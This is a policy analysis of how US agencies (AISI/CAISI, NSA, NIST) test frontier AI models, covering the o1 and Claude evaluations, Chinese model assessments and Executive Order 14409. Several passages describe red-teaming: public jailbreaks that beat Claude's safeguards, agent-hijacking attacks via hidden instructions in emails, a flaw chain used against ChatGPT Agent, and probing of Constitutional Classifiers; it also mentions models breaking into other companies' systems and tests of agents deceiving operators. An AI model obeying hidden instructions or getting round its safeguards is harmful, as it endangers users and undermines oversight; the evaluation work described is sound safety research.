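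In the hacking tests, each model worked as an agent. A program gave it a task, ran the command it proposed, showed it the result and repeated the cycle until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. AISI took its 40 challenges from public "capture the flag" competitions, in which players break into a system to find a hidden string of text. In the o1 test, each model had ten attempts at every challenge and passed if at least one succeeded.

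The table gives the scores from two reports by US AISI and UK AISI, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, with the best comparison model's score in brackets. The comparison models were the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1-preview, plus the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the o1 test.

| Test | Run by | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
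|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | AISI | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking tasks at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice | UK AISI | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning models, where 100% matches the best human result | AISI | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

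o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no other model solved, but otherwise did about as well as the models already on sale. None of the five models in the o1 test solved any of the 16 hacking challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

The scores also depended on how the institutes set up the tests. The upgraded Claude solved 36% of the apprentice-level tasks in the first test and 46% a month later, when the institutes used it as a comparison model. Its score for improving machine-learning models fell from 57% to no more than 49%. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned in their technical report on Claude that the results did not show whether any model was safe to release.

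AISI tested the models on biology using LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical research tasks, such as interpreting DNA sequences and correcting laboratory instructions. Both models scored below human experts in most categories. When given software for analysing DNA, Claude beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, and o1 came close.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) said in their technical report on o1 that AISI was still uncertain what these biology results meant for real-world risk. A LAB-Bench score shows whether a model can answer a researcher's questions, but not whether would-be attackers get stuck on those questions. An agency with information about real plots might have known whether they do.

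Both institutes also tested Claude's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The publicly available jailbreaks that AISI used worked in most cases. The o1 test had no section on safeguards, and neither test had one on nuclear or chemical weapons.

### The experts who helped with o1

The institutes said their own staff tested Claude, and they named no other US agency. They said their staff also tested o1, with experts from NSA and CISA helping AISI on the cyber tests and experts from NIH and Homeland Security helping it on the biology tests.

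According to the technical report, the cyber experts and AISI's own specialists read transcripts of o1 and the comparison models attempting the challenges. They gave opinions on how hard and realistic the challenges were, and on what the models' strengths and weaknesses would mean for real hacking. Borrowing experts for this was sensible, because a real network may not have the solution and flag that every competition puzzle has, and somebody who breaks into networks for a living can judge whether success at the puzzle matters.

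The experts could probably read only a small part of the material, because five models made ten attempts at each of 40 challenges, or 2,000 attempts of up to 100 messages each. The technical report omits the number of experts and the time they spent. Its cyber results are success rates, without a summary of the experts' opinions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA thought the challenges were good.

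Even less is known about the help with the biology test, because the report's biology chapter describes no work by outside experts. NIH and Homeland Security specialists may have helped to choose the questions, checked the model's answers or advised on what the scores meant. Still, this is the only test in which the NIH is on record as having a role beyond its membership of the TRAINS taskforce.

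All four agencies belonged to the taskforce. AISI announced it the day after publishing the Claude results and four weeks before publishing the o1 results. The agencies' help with o1 may therefore have been the taskforce's first work, but the institutes' summary of the o1 test does not mention the taskforce.

The documents mention no contribution from the agencies other than people. AISI used public questions and challenges, and the documents don't mention a secure room, a classified network or secret threat information. The o1 test is good evidence that AISI could get advice from the NSA within weeks, but not that it could arrange a classified test.

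### Evaluations of Chinese models

After its o1 evaluation, NIST published evaluations of Chinese models, using American models for comparison. Most of the Chinese models were open-weight, so anyone could download and run them, and CAISI did not need their developers' permission to test them.

| Published | Model | Tested by | Risks covered | Help from other US agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | CAISI | Hacking, agent hijacking, jailbreaks, Chinese government narratives | Unnamed agencies helped to build some tests |
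| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | Hacking, censorship | None named |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Hacking | None named |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking, agent hijacking, cyber and biological safeguards | None named |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | CAISI and UK AISI | Hacking | None named |

Most of these evaluations also measured general abilities, such as mathematics and software engineering.

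The September 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more hacking and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. It was also 12 times as likely to follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in material it read, such as an email, which is called agent hijacking.

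NIST said that CAISI had built some of the private benchmarks with universities and "other federal agencies". Unlike the advice on o1, this help contributed to the test itself. NIST did not name the agencies or say which benchmarks they had worked on. They might have supplied hacking tasks, or helped with the questions that measured how often a model repeated Chinese government narratives, which are unrelated to weapons.

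CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Both models scored 40% on Cybench, the set of 40 hacking challenges CAISI had used to test o1, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

By 2026, CAISI had harder tests. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro could solve 32% of 285 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Overall, CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months.

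Part of the difference came from PortBench, a private software test on which the Chinese model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Private tests are valuable because a developer cannot train its model on the questions, even by accident. CAISI built PortBench itself and took the hacking challenges from a platform at Arizona State University. CAISI could evidently make good software and cyber tests without another US agency, at least when the tests did not depend on secrets.

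Its biological tests were more limited. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI asked the models its own sensitive biological questions, and GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. The test measured "compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a model that gave detailed but useless instructions could get the same score as one that gave correct ones.

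That is reasonable for a test of safeguards, which only needs to show whether a model refuses. CAISI would have needed experts, and perhaps a secret grading key, to judge how dangerous the answers were. The Department of Homeland Security or an Energy Department laboratory could have supplied both, but the assessment does not report that either did.

CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a benchmark in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never got as far as running its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. But in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. The attack would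 take a human expert about 20 hours.

NIST published the Kimi K3 results on 23 July 2026, after the reported June order to stop publishing. It later posted an item about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. If the order was as broad as reported, it evidently still allowed work on Chinese models.

### Security work with American companies

In its most detailed published work on American systems, CAISI looked for security flaws. In July 2025 it tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for a user. CAISI had early access to the product and attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the centre found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

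CAISI first thought the flaws were harmless because other protections blocked them. It then combined them with an agent-hijacking attack, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It credited a CAISI team that had expertise in cybersecurity and AI agent security, and did not mention the NSA or CISA.

OpenAI also wrote that CAISI had been evaluating its models' abilities in cyber, chemical-biological and other national-security fields for more than a year. AISI's published test of o1 covered biology but had no chemistry section, so CAISI has probably run unpublished chemical tests. OpenAI did not say who helped with them. UK AISI did the biological red-teaming that OpenAI described in detail.

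Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to catch attempts to get round Claude's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the government testers received versions of Claude ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with internal documents and the filters' live scores. They found several weaknesses, one of which led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards.

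Anthropic praised the governments' expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack and how). Some of that expertise may have come from the intelligence agencies, but the company named only the two institutes. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) likewise names UK AISI as the only partner and attributes the American work to CAISI's own scientists.

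A company has little reason to list every government participant, so its failure to mention other US agencies is only weak evidence that none took part. NIST's failure to mention them is somewhat stronger evidence, because it had named four agencies in the o1 test. The most likely explanation is that CAISI's own staff had the skills to do this work with only British help.

### What the 2026 agreements allow

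On 5 May 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covering joint research and tests of models before and after their release. NIST said the agreements built on earlier partnerships, "which have been renegotiated" to fit the Trump administration's priorities. MeriTalk, a government-technology news outlet, took the earlier partnerships to be the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Nextgov thought they were earlier agreements with the same three companies.

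MeriTalk's reading is more likely, because NIST had publicly announced the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, CAISI had up-to-date agreements with five leading American developers. It is less clear whether all five agreements allow classified testing, because NIST's statement that "the agreements support testing in classified environments" could refer only to the three new agreements or also to the renegotiated ones.

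"Support" is also vague. An agreement could support classified testing by letting the government install a copy of the model on a secure network, or only by letting the company's cleared employees discuss secret results. Nextgov wrote that the models would undergo classified tests, but its summary line said only that the deal "allows" them. Neither the announcement nor Nextgov's article identifies an agency that would run such a test, or a network or facility where it would take place.

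NIST was more definite about safeguards, saying that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, CAISI tested the abilities of the American comparison models without the filters that normally surround them, but the models could still refuse requests, as their developers had trained them to do. CAISI may therefore have slightly underestimated their abilities.

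NIST said only that evaluators from other agencies "may" take part. Microsoft wrote in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that testing for national-security risks depends on expertise held by CAISI, UK AISI and "the government agencies they work with". But the joint work it described consists of better methods, shared datasets and repeatable procedures for finding a model's weaknesses. Microsoft did not name those agencies or mention classified tests.

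### More than 40 evaluations

The May 2026 announcement contains NIST's only public count of its tests. NIST explained that the agreements allow evaluation before release, assessment after release and other research. It then wrote that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations". Some were of advanced models that were still unreleased.

The word "such" could cover all three kinds of work, so the number can't be read as a count of pre-deployment evaluations. NIST also did not define an evaluation, so CAISI might count a month of work on one model once, or it might count each version of the model separately. Four days before the announcement, CAISI had published a chart comparing 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Each model's results required some testing, which CAISI may or may not have included in its total.

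By then, NIST had published evaluations of seven models: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, four from DeepSeek, and Kimi K2 Thinking. If each counts as one evaluation, more than 30 others remain unpublished. If the total covers only work under the company agreements, the five Chinese models don't count toward it, and the unpublished share is larger.

NIST did not say that any of the 40 tests CAISI had finished were classified. The announcement mentions classified environments only in describing what the agreements allow. A test of an unreleased model is not necessarily classified, either.

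The published tests were almost certainly unclassified, because they relied on public or privately built benchmarks and CAISI released the results. In July 2026, CAISI was still testing American models through cloud services. It downloaded Chinese models from a public website and tested them on its own cloud servers. This fits the centre's unclassified remit, although its job advertisements for staff with security clearances suggest that it also had some classified work.

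Anywhere from zero to more than 30 of the 40 evaluations could therefore have been classified. The evidence fits a low number better, particularly if the renegotiated agreements were the first to include terms for classified testing, because CAISI would then have completed many of the 40 before those terms were in place.

There is slightly more evidence about other agencies. They supplied people for at least one evaluation, that of o1, and helped to build tests for another, the first of DeepSeek. They may have contributed to more, because NIST also says that their experts regularly give feedback through TRAINS, which could have improved many of the tests without being credited. NIST has not published how many of the 40 evaluations involved another agency, but Congress or an auditor could find out by asking for that number and what each agency did.

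### What NIST offered its partners

In exchange for experts, NIST could let other agencies examine unreleased models, often with weaker safeguards. It could also offer skill in testing them. A virologist who types a few questions into a chatbot may conclude that it knows little, while CAISI can give the same model software tools and many attempts. CAISI can also compare a new score with those of dozens of other models on the same tests to see whether it is unusual.

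Some partners could get access without NIST. The NNSA tested Claude through its own partnership with Anthropic, and Los Alamos dealt directly with OpenAI. MeriTalk noted that the Pentagon had also made its own deals with large technology companies by May 2026. However, an agency that buys a model for everyday use does not necessarily receive the next one early or without filters. Any agency can download open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, without NIST's help.

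The NNSA has nuclear secrets that AI companies can't get elsewhere, and the Pentagon has a lot of money to spend. Other agencies have less to offer. The NIH, for example, has neither advantage and would probably struggle to persuade a company to lend it an unreleased model. CISA still lacked access to Claude Mythos weeks after its release. NIST's agreements were therefore probably most useful to the agencies with the least bargaining power, if CAISI invited them to take part.

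Companies also had reasons to prefer NIST, which does not regulate them and, unlike the NSA, does not spy. In his June 2026 letter, Senator Budd called NIST's experts a "trusted resource" for AI developers and urged the White House to let CAISI and the NSA work together.

Anthropic's case suggests that this trust had practical value. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated more than four months after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, yet it includes results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview with their outer filters switched off. Switching off those filters would normally require Anthropic's cooperation. CAISI's access had lasted through at least the first months of the dispute, but this does not show that it had a permanent exemption, because the six-month phase-out was not yet over.

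NIST's position as the companies' main contact became less secure in the autumn. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the force is to carry out an accord between the White House and six frontier developers. Under the plan, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let the industry set up an organisation to regulate its own safety and security. An intelligence agency that wants early access to a model could now ask through Clayton rather than a small centre in the Commerce Department.

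## Cyber testing and the shift to the National Security Agency

In June 2026 President Trump gave the director of the NSA the power to decide which AI models are good enough at hacking to need an early government review. Biden had already assigned classified cyber tests to the agency in 2024, but he made NIST's AI Safety Institute the companies' main contact and told the NSA to coordinate with it. Under Trump's Executive Order 14409, the officials who build the test only have to consult NIST. The White House has kept most of the resulting programme secret, including parts that are not classified.

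### The NSA's first testing assignment

The NSA's director announced the agency's AI Security Center in September 2023, according to Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). The center brought together the agency's existing work on AI security. U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* lists evaluation methods among the center's subjects, but the aim was to help the military, the intelligence agencies and their contractors adopt AI safely, which is different from testing whether a commercial model could help a criminal break into a power company.

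In October 2024, Biden gave the NSA's center the added job of testing AI models' offensive cyber abilities. The center had 120 days, until 21 February 2025, to become capable of "rapid systematic classified testing." The White House wanted the tests to measure how far a misused model could speed up hacking operations. The NSA therefore needed a standard set of tests it could run quickly on each new model, which takes more preparation than having a few experts try a model out.

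The NSA has not said publicly whether it met the deadline. The center's public output is security advice, such as the guidance the NSA and its partners issued in May 2025 on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. The center's page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, uses its new name and describes finding weaknesses in AI systems and promoting good security, but does not mention testing commercial models for misuse.

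Reports from 2026 give better evidence that the NSA can judge a model's hacking ability. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, although its parent, the Defense Department, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. By August the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks, according to *New York Times* reporting relayed in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). It was also evaluating how well the model found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

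These were trials of a tool that the NSA wanted to use. A misuse test, by contrast, has to establish what a less skilled attacker could do with the model and produce scores that are comparable across models. More than 15 months after Biden's deadline, Trump's order told officials to "develop" such a test, which is weak evidence that the NSA still had none in June 2026. The officials may have had existing work to build on, since Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the new arrangements were expected to mirror evaluations already under way.

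### Mythos and the dispute over who should test

Anthropic held Mythos back from public release because the model could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's abilities by early May, and Chinese developers were trying to catch up. Anthropic's restraint could therefore delay the spread of such models only briefly. The White House, after spending its first year undoing Biden's AI safety policies, began to consider a formal government role in vetting new models.

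Officials disagreed about which department should have that role. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) recounts a May report in *The Washington Post* that the White House had proposed an AI evaluation centre within the intelligence community and that Commerce officials were resisting. Commerce was expanding its own programme at the time. It announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, a week after White House officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans.

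It is hard to tell how dangerous Mythos was to well-defended networks. In June Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that, according to the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, the model had needed only hours to get into nearly all of "our classified systems". Defense One (2026) reported that a US official later disputed Warner's account through an editor at *The Economist*. The official said that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was a red-teaming exercise on internal networks. Neither account gives enough detail to compare Mythos with a skilled human team.

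### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to design a classified test and a voluntary arrangement with developers.

| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified test and design the voluntary arrangement | Treasury, Defense (through the NSA's director) and Homeland Security (through CISA's director) | The National Cyber Director, the White House science adviser and the Commerce Secretary (through NIST's director) |
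| Decide that a model is a "covered frontier model" | The NSA's director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, as appropriate, others in the Defense Department |

The process starts with a classified benchmark that measures "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that reaches a threshold on the benchmark becomes a *covered frontier model*. The text is slightly unclear about who sets the threshold. The three departments "determine the threshold", but the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. This could mean the director sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists assumes both. The letter from Senator Budd's office describes a different power, deciding when to share assessments with developers, but the text gives that power to the three departments together.

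The threshold is secret, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate". The secrecy makes it harder for a company to tune a model to score just below the threshold. A company may also have to ask the government whether its new model is covered, which the order provides for. To answer, the NSA would need the model itself or detailed test results from the company. The access clause applies only to models that are already covered, so the company and the NSA have to arrange the first test separately.

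If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) notes that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the first outside partners receive the model, although news reports often describe them as coming before a public release. If a company released a model in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the government could have it long before the public. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could presumably offer only three. The company and the government then choose the trusted partners together, to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power grids.

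The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval for new models, so a company can decline to take part, or release a model that worries the NSA. But the government has other ways to apply pressure. In June it put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). This would probably influence a company deciding whether to volunteer its next model. Parts of the NSA also temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute.

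NIST has less influence under this order than AISI had in 2024. In federal orders, "in consultation with" usually means that officials must ask for advice but may ignore it. NIST's director also has a role only in designing the system, and the NSA's director need not consult NIST about a particular model. The order does not mention CAISI.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources the benchmark needs and which organisations should do the technical work. CAISI could therefore have done some of that work, since it already had staff who built such tests.

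### The halt to CAISI's publications

A week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo, summarising the report, named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order had assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that carrying out Trump's AI policy was a "whole-of-government effort".

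In his letter of 26 June, Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI keep publishing where possible, because its findings help researchers and companies outside the government. He cited CAISI's work on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, which lets businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and did not ask for the agency to lose its new role.

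CAISI was publishing assessments of Chinese models again by 17 July, 38 days after the *Journal*'s report, so the halt was either narrow or short. It is hard to say what the public lost from the halt, because CAISI has not published a full report on an American model since the o1 test in December 2024. CAISI may have had reports on American models ready in June, or no plans to publish any.

The July reports still contained some information about American models. UK AISI and CAISI reported that the strongest American models completed an average of 28.5 steps in the simulated 32-step attack used to test Kimi K3, compared with 17 for Kimi K3 and 11 for GLM-5.2. CAISI was therefore still measuring the hacking abilities of leading American models seven weeks after Trump signed the order, and could still publish at least group averages.

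### The unreleased framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework on time. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported on 3 August that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The framework was supposed to explain how a developer finds out whether its model is covered, how the government will protect a model it borrows, and who counts as a trusted partner. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that news that the framework was final came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems.

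The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 4 August officials went over the framework with companies including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House planned to give details only to companies that take part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

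A few terms have leaked. According to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, the three companies asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference, and the White House agreed. The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models. When the companies met officials, the White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations.

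Five Democratic senators, including Warner and Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to senior officials on 3 August. They asked how the government would decide whether a model was a national-security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal a decision or fix a problem. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The senators argued that unpredictable restrictions on American models could drive customers to Chinese ones.

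Critics outside Congress had similar complaints. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public would not learn the criteria or the reasoning behind any result. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics worried the government was quietly giving some companies a head start. A small developer that was not at the meeting has to decide whether to volunteer without knowing the terms, which its largest rivals helped revise.

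The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued for government records under the Freedom of Information Act, as Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The White House science office soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all the useful text blacked out. The pages mainly confirmed that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

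Protect Democracy and the administration reached an agreement in September. But in early November the office of National Cyber Director Cairncross declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Cairncross had also helped to stop CAISI's publications.

### Whether the tests have begun

On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models". He described many conversations with frontier AI companies but did not name the companies or say whether any had lent the NSA an unreleased model. Defense One cautioned that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully running. "Access" could mean using a model through the company's service, installing a copy on a government network, or receiving it for a security test.

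Companies had shown models to the government before the framework existed. OpenAI worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. These cases are good evidence that leading companies will cooperate, but weaker evidence about the NSA, because Forlini does not specify which agency examined the models, and CAISI had its own agreements with both companies.

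CAISI's current role in the classified tests is also unclear. NIST says the centre, now called CAISSI, is to coordinate with the intelligence agencies on methods, which could include helping the NSA build its benchmark. The centre's visible work since the summer has been on unclassified subjects. NIST lists advice on preparing for incidents while training and testing AI, and draft guidance on measuring uplift, which is how much more people can do with AI than without it. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST also started a separate evaluation programme in July that grades models on unpublished data.

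The NSA's programme excludes open-weight models, so in effect it covers closed models, nearly all of them American, while CAISI tests the Chinese open-weight ones in public. This division suits both organisations, since anyone can download an open-weight model and its developer is unlikely to give the NSA early access. But the exclusion will matter more as open models improve. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. If an open model passes the secret threshold, the order's 30 days of early access will not slow its spread.

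### The case for the NSA

The NSA breaks into foreign networks and defends American military ones, so its staff know what a real attack requires. CAISI's simulated company network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, but NSA hackers could build a test with active defenders. They also know which techniques foreign hackers already use, so they can judge whether a model would give those hackers anything new. The best tests might use flaws that nobody has fixed, and those tests belong on a classified network. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, described the NSA as "where our real computational brains are" and said it would be "insane" not to give the agency early access.

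CAISI could instead borrow NSA experts, as AISI did for the o1 test, but the NSA is likely to put more staff and better tests into its own programme than into another agency's. AISI used public hacking challenges to test o1 even though NSA experts were advising it. The need for expertise and secrecy is a strong argument for having the NSA run the classified tests, and Biden had accepted that argument in 2024.

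It is less clear whether the NSA has the computers for this testing. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were especially short of advanced chips because they had not budgeted enough for suitable facilities. They mostly ran their classified models on Amazon's cloud. The NSA, too, may have to rely on someone else's equipment, although it can pay for far more than NIST can.

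A more serious difficulty is that the NSA wants to use the models it tests. A company that lends it an unreleased model for a safety test also shows a powerful hacking tool to an agency whose work includes hacking. Within 30 days, such a model might find many unknown flaws in common software. The NSA could report them to the manufacturers or keep some for spying. The order requires limits on how the government uses a borrowed model, and a separate section sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find flaws and coordinate repairs. These could be good protections, but the limits on use are in the unpublished framework.

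Himes thought the Commerce Department should also have a role. A company might trust NIST with a model it would hesitate to give to the NSA, because NIST has no use for a hacking tool.

### The case against the shift

The officials had reason to complain about duplicated work. By June 2026, CAISI had a cyber team, agreements with companies and a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges. Building a second programme costs money and takes up the time of a small number of specialists. Each company may also have to negotiate twice and prepare its model for two sets of testers.

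An open test and a secret one can measure different things. CAISI can compare dozens of models on the same public tasks, while the NSA can check whether the best of them succeed against realistic defences. Some overlap is also useful. Measurement laboratories often have two teams measure the same thing, because a disagreement can reveal a mistake that neither would have found alone. This works only if the teams compare results, but NSM-25's requirement that agencies share results with CAISI ended three days after Trump signed the new order.

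The loss of public findings is harder to justify. Campus Technology reasonably notes that a published set of offensive tests could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. That is a reason to hide the questions, and perhaps the exact scores, but not the government's rules for borrowing a model or whether it has tested one. Hospitals and banks choosing an AI product do not know whether it went through the review or what passing would mean. CAISI's reports on Chinese models are some help, but American hospitals are more likely to use American ones.

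The third objection is that the NSA's director may both set the standard and apply it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch errors, and proposes independent assessors. In the order's defence, the director must consult three other officials, and the consequences of a decision are modest. If the NSA wrongly covers a model, a willing company loses up to 30 days. An outside assessor would add cost and delay to a review with little time to spare.

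That defence works better for models wrongly included than for models wrongly left out. If the benchmark misses a dangerous ability, the company releases the model without a review, and nobody outside the government can tell that the test failed. CAISI could provide a check. If its open tests rank a model among the best at hacking and the NSA has not covered it, either CAISI or the NSA has probably made a mistake. But CAISI would need the NSA to tell it which models are covered, which the published order does not require.

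Secrecy could also concentrate risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. The NSA's networks are presumably harder to break into than most, but Warner's account of Mythos, if even partly right, raises concerns about their security.

### Who leads on the other risks

Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber abilities. For other risks, the centre's published remit and the non-binding 2024 agreement between the Energy and Commerce departments set out who is responsible. The table shows who leads as of December 2026, assuming neither department has withdrawn from the agreement without announcing it.

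| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CAISSI | NSA |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy | Energy, in practice through the NNSA |
| Chemical and biological | CAISSI | No public lead, though Energy may perform them |
| Autonomy and loss of control | CAISSI | No public lead |

Energy's role in assessing nuclear risks is the most secure, because it controls Restricted Data by law and employs the weapons physicists. The arrangements for chemical and biological risks are the least secure. The *Journal* reported that the instruction to CAISI came amid concern about biological weapons as well as cyberattacks. Officials restricted CAISI's reports on biological risks without giving anyone else the job of producing them, and the order gave no agency a new duty to test for those risks.

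The threshold would also exclude a specialised model that can design proteins but cannot hack, however dangerous it might be if misused. A general-purpose model that is good at both biology and hacking would probably be covered. The order provides for access by the "Federal Government", not only the NSA, so biologists from the Department of Energy or CAISI could in principle test such a model during the same 30 days. Whether they may do so depends on the framework's limits on use and on whether the NSA invites them.

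## Proposals to replace or secure the borrowed capacity

NIST's centre depends on other agencies' goodwill, and members of Congress and think tanks have proposed four main ways to change that. Congress could give the centre more money and staff of its own, or write its partnerships into law. The government could hire research centres whose staff already hold security clearances. The national-security agencies could also lend the centre people and form joint teams with it.

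The table shows which of NIST's shortages each proposal would remove, judging by its published terms.

| Proposal | People | Clearances | Secure facilities | Threat information | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A larger centre | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Partnerships written into law | If Energy agrees | No | If Energy agrees | No | No |
| Cleared research centres | Yes, but for the NSA | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
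| Staff loans and joint teams | For a time | Yes, for borrowed staff | Only at the lender's site | Partly | If the lender pays |

None of the bills appears to have become law. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Borrowing or owning

The main argument for borrowing from other agencies is that some expertise is too rare to duplicate. A measurement agency could hardly justify its own group of nuclear weapon designers. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats said that testing whether a model can design a biological or nuclear weapon might need "national security expertise". The aide thought outside testers might be able to check whether AI agents deceive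 their operators. Borrowing can also start quickly, as it did when the NSA advised AISI on OpenAI's o1.

Agencies that lend capacity to NIST put their own work first, so a NIST test may have to wait if the Department of Energy has a busy year. A president can also change the terms, as Trump did when he ended the agencies' duty to share test results with the centre.

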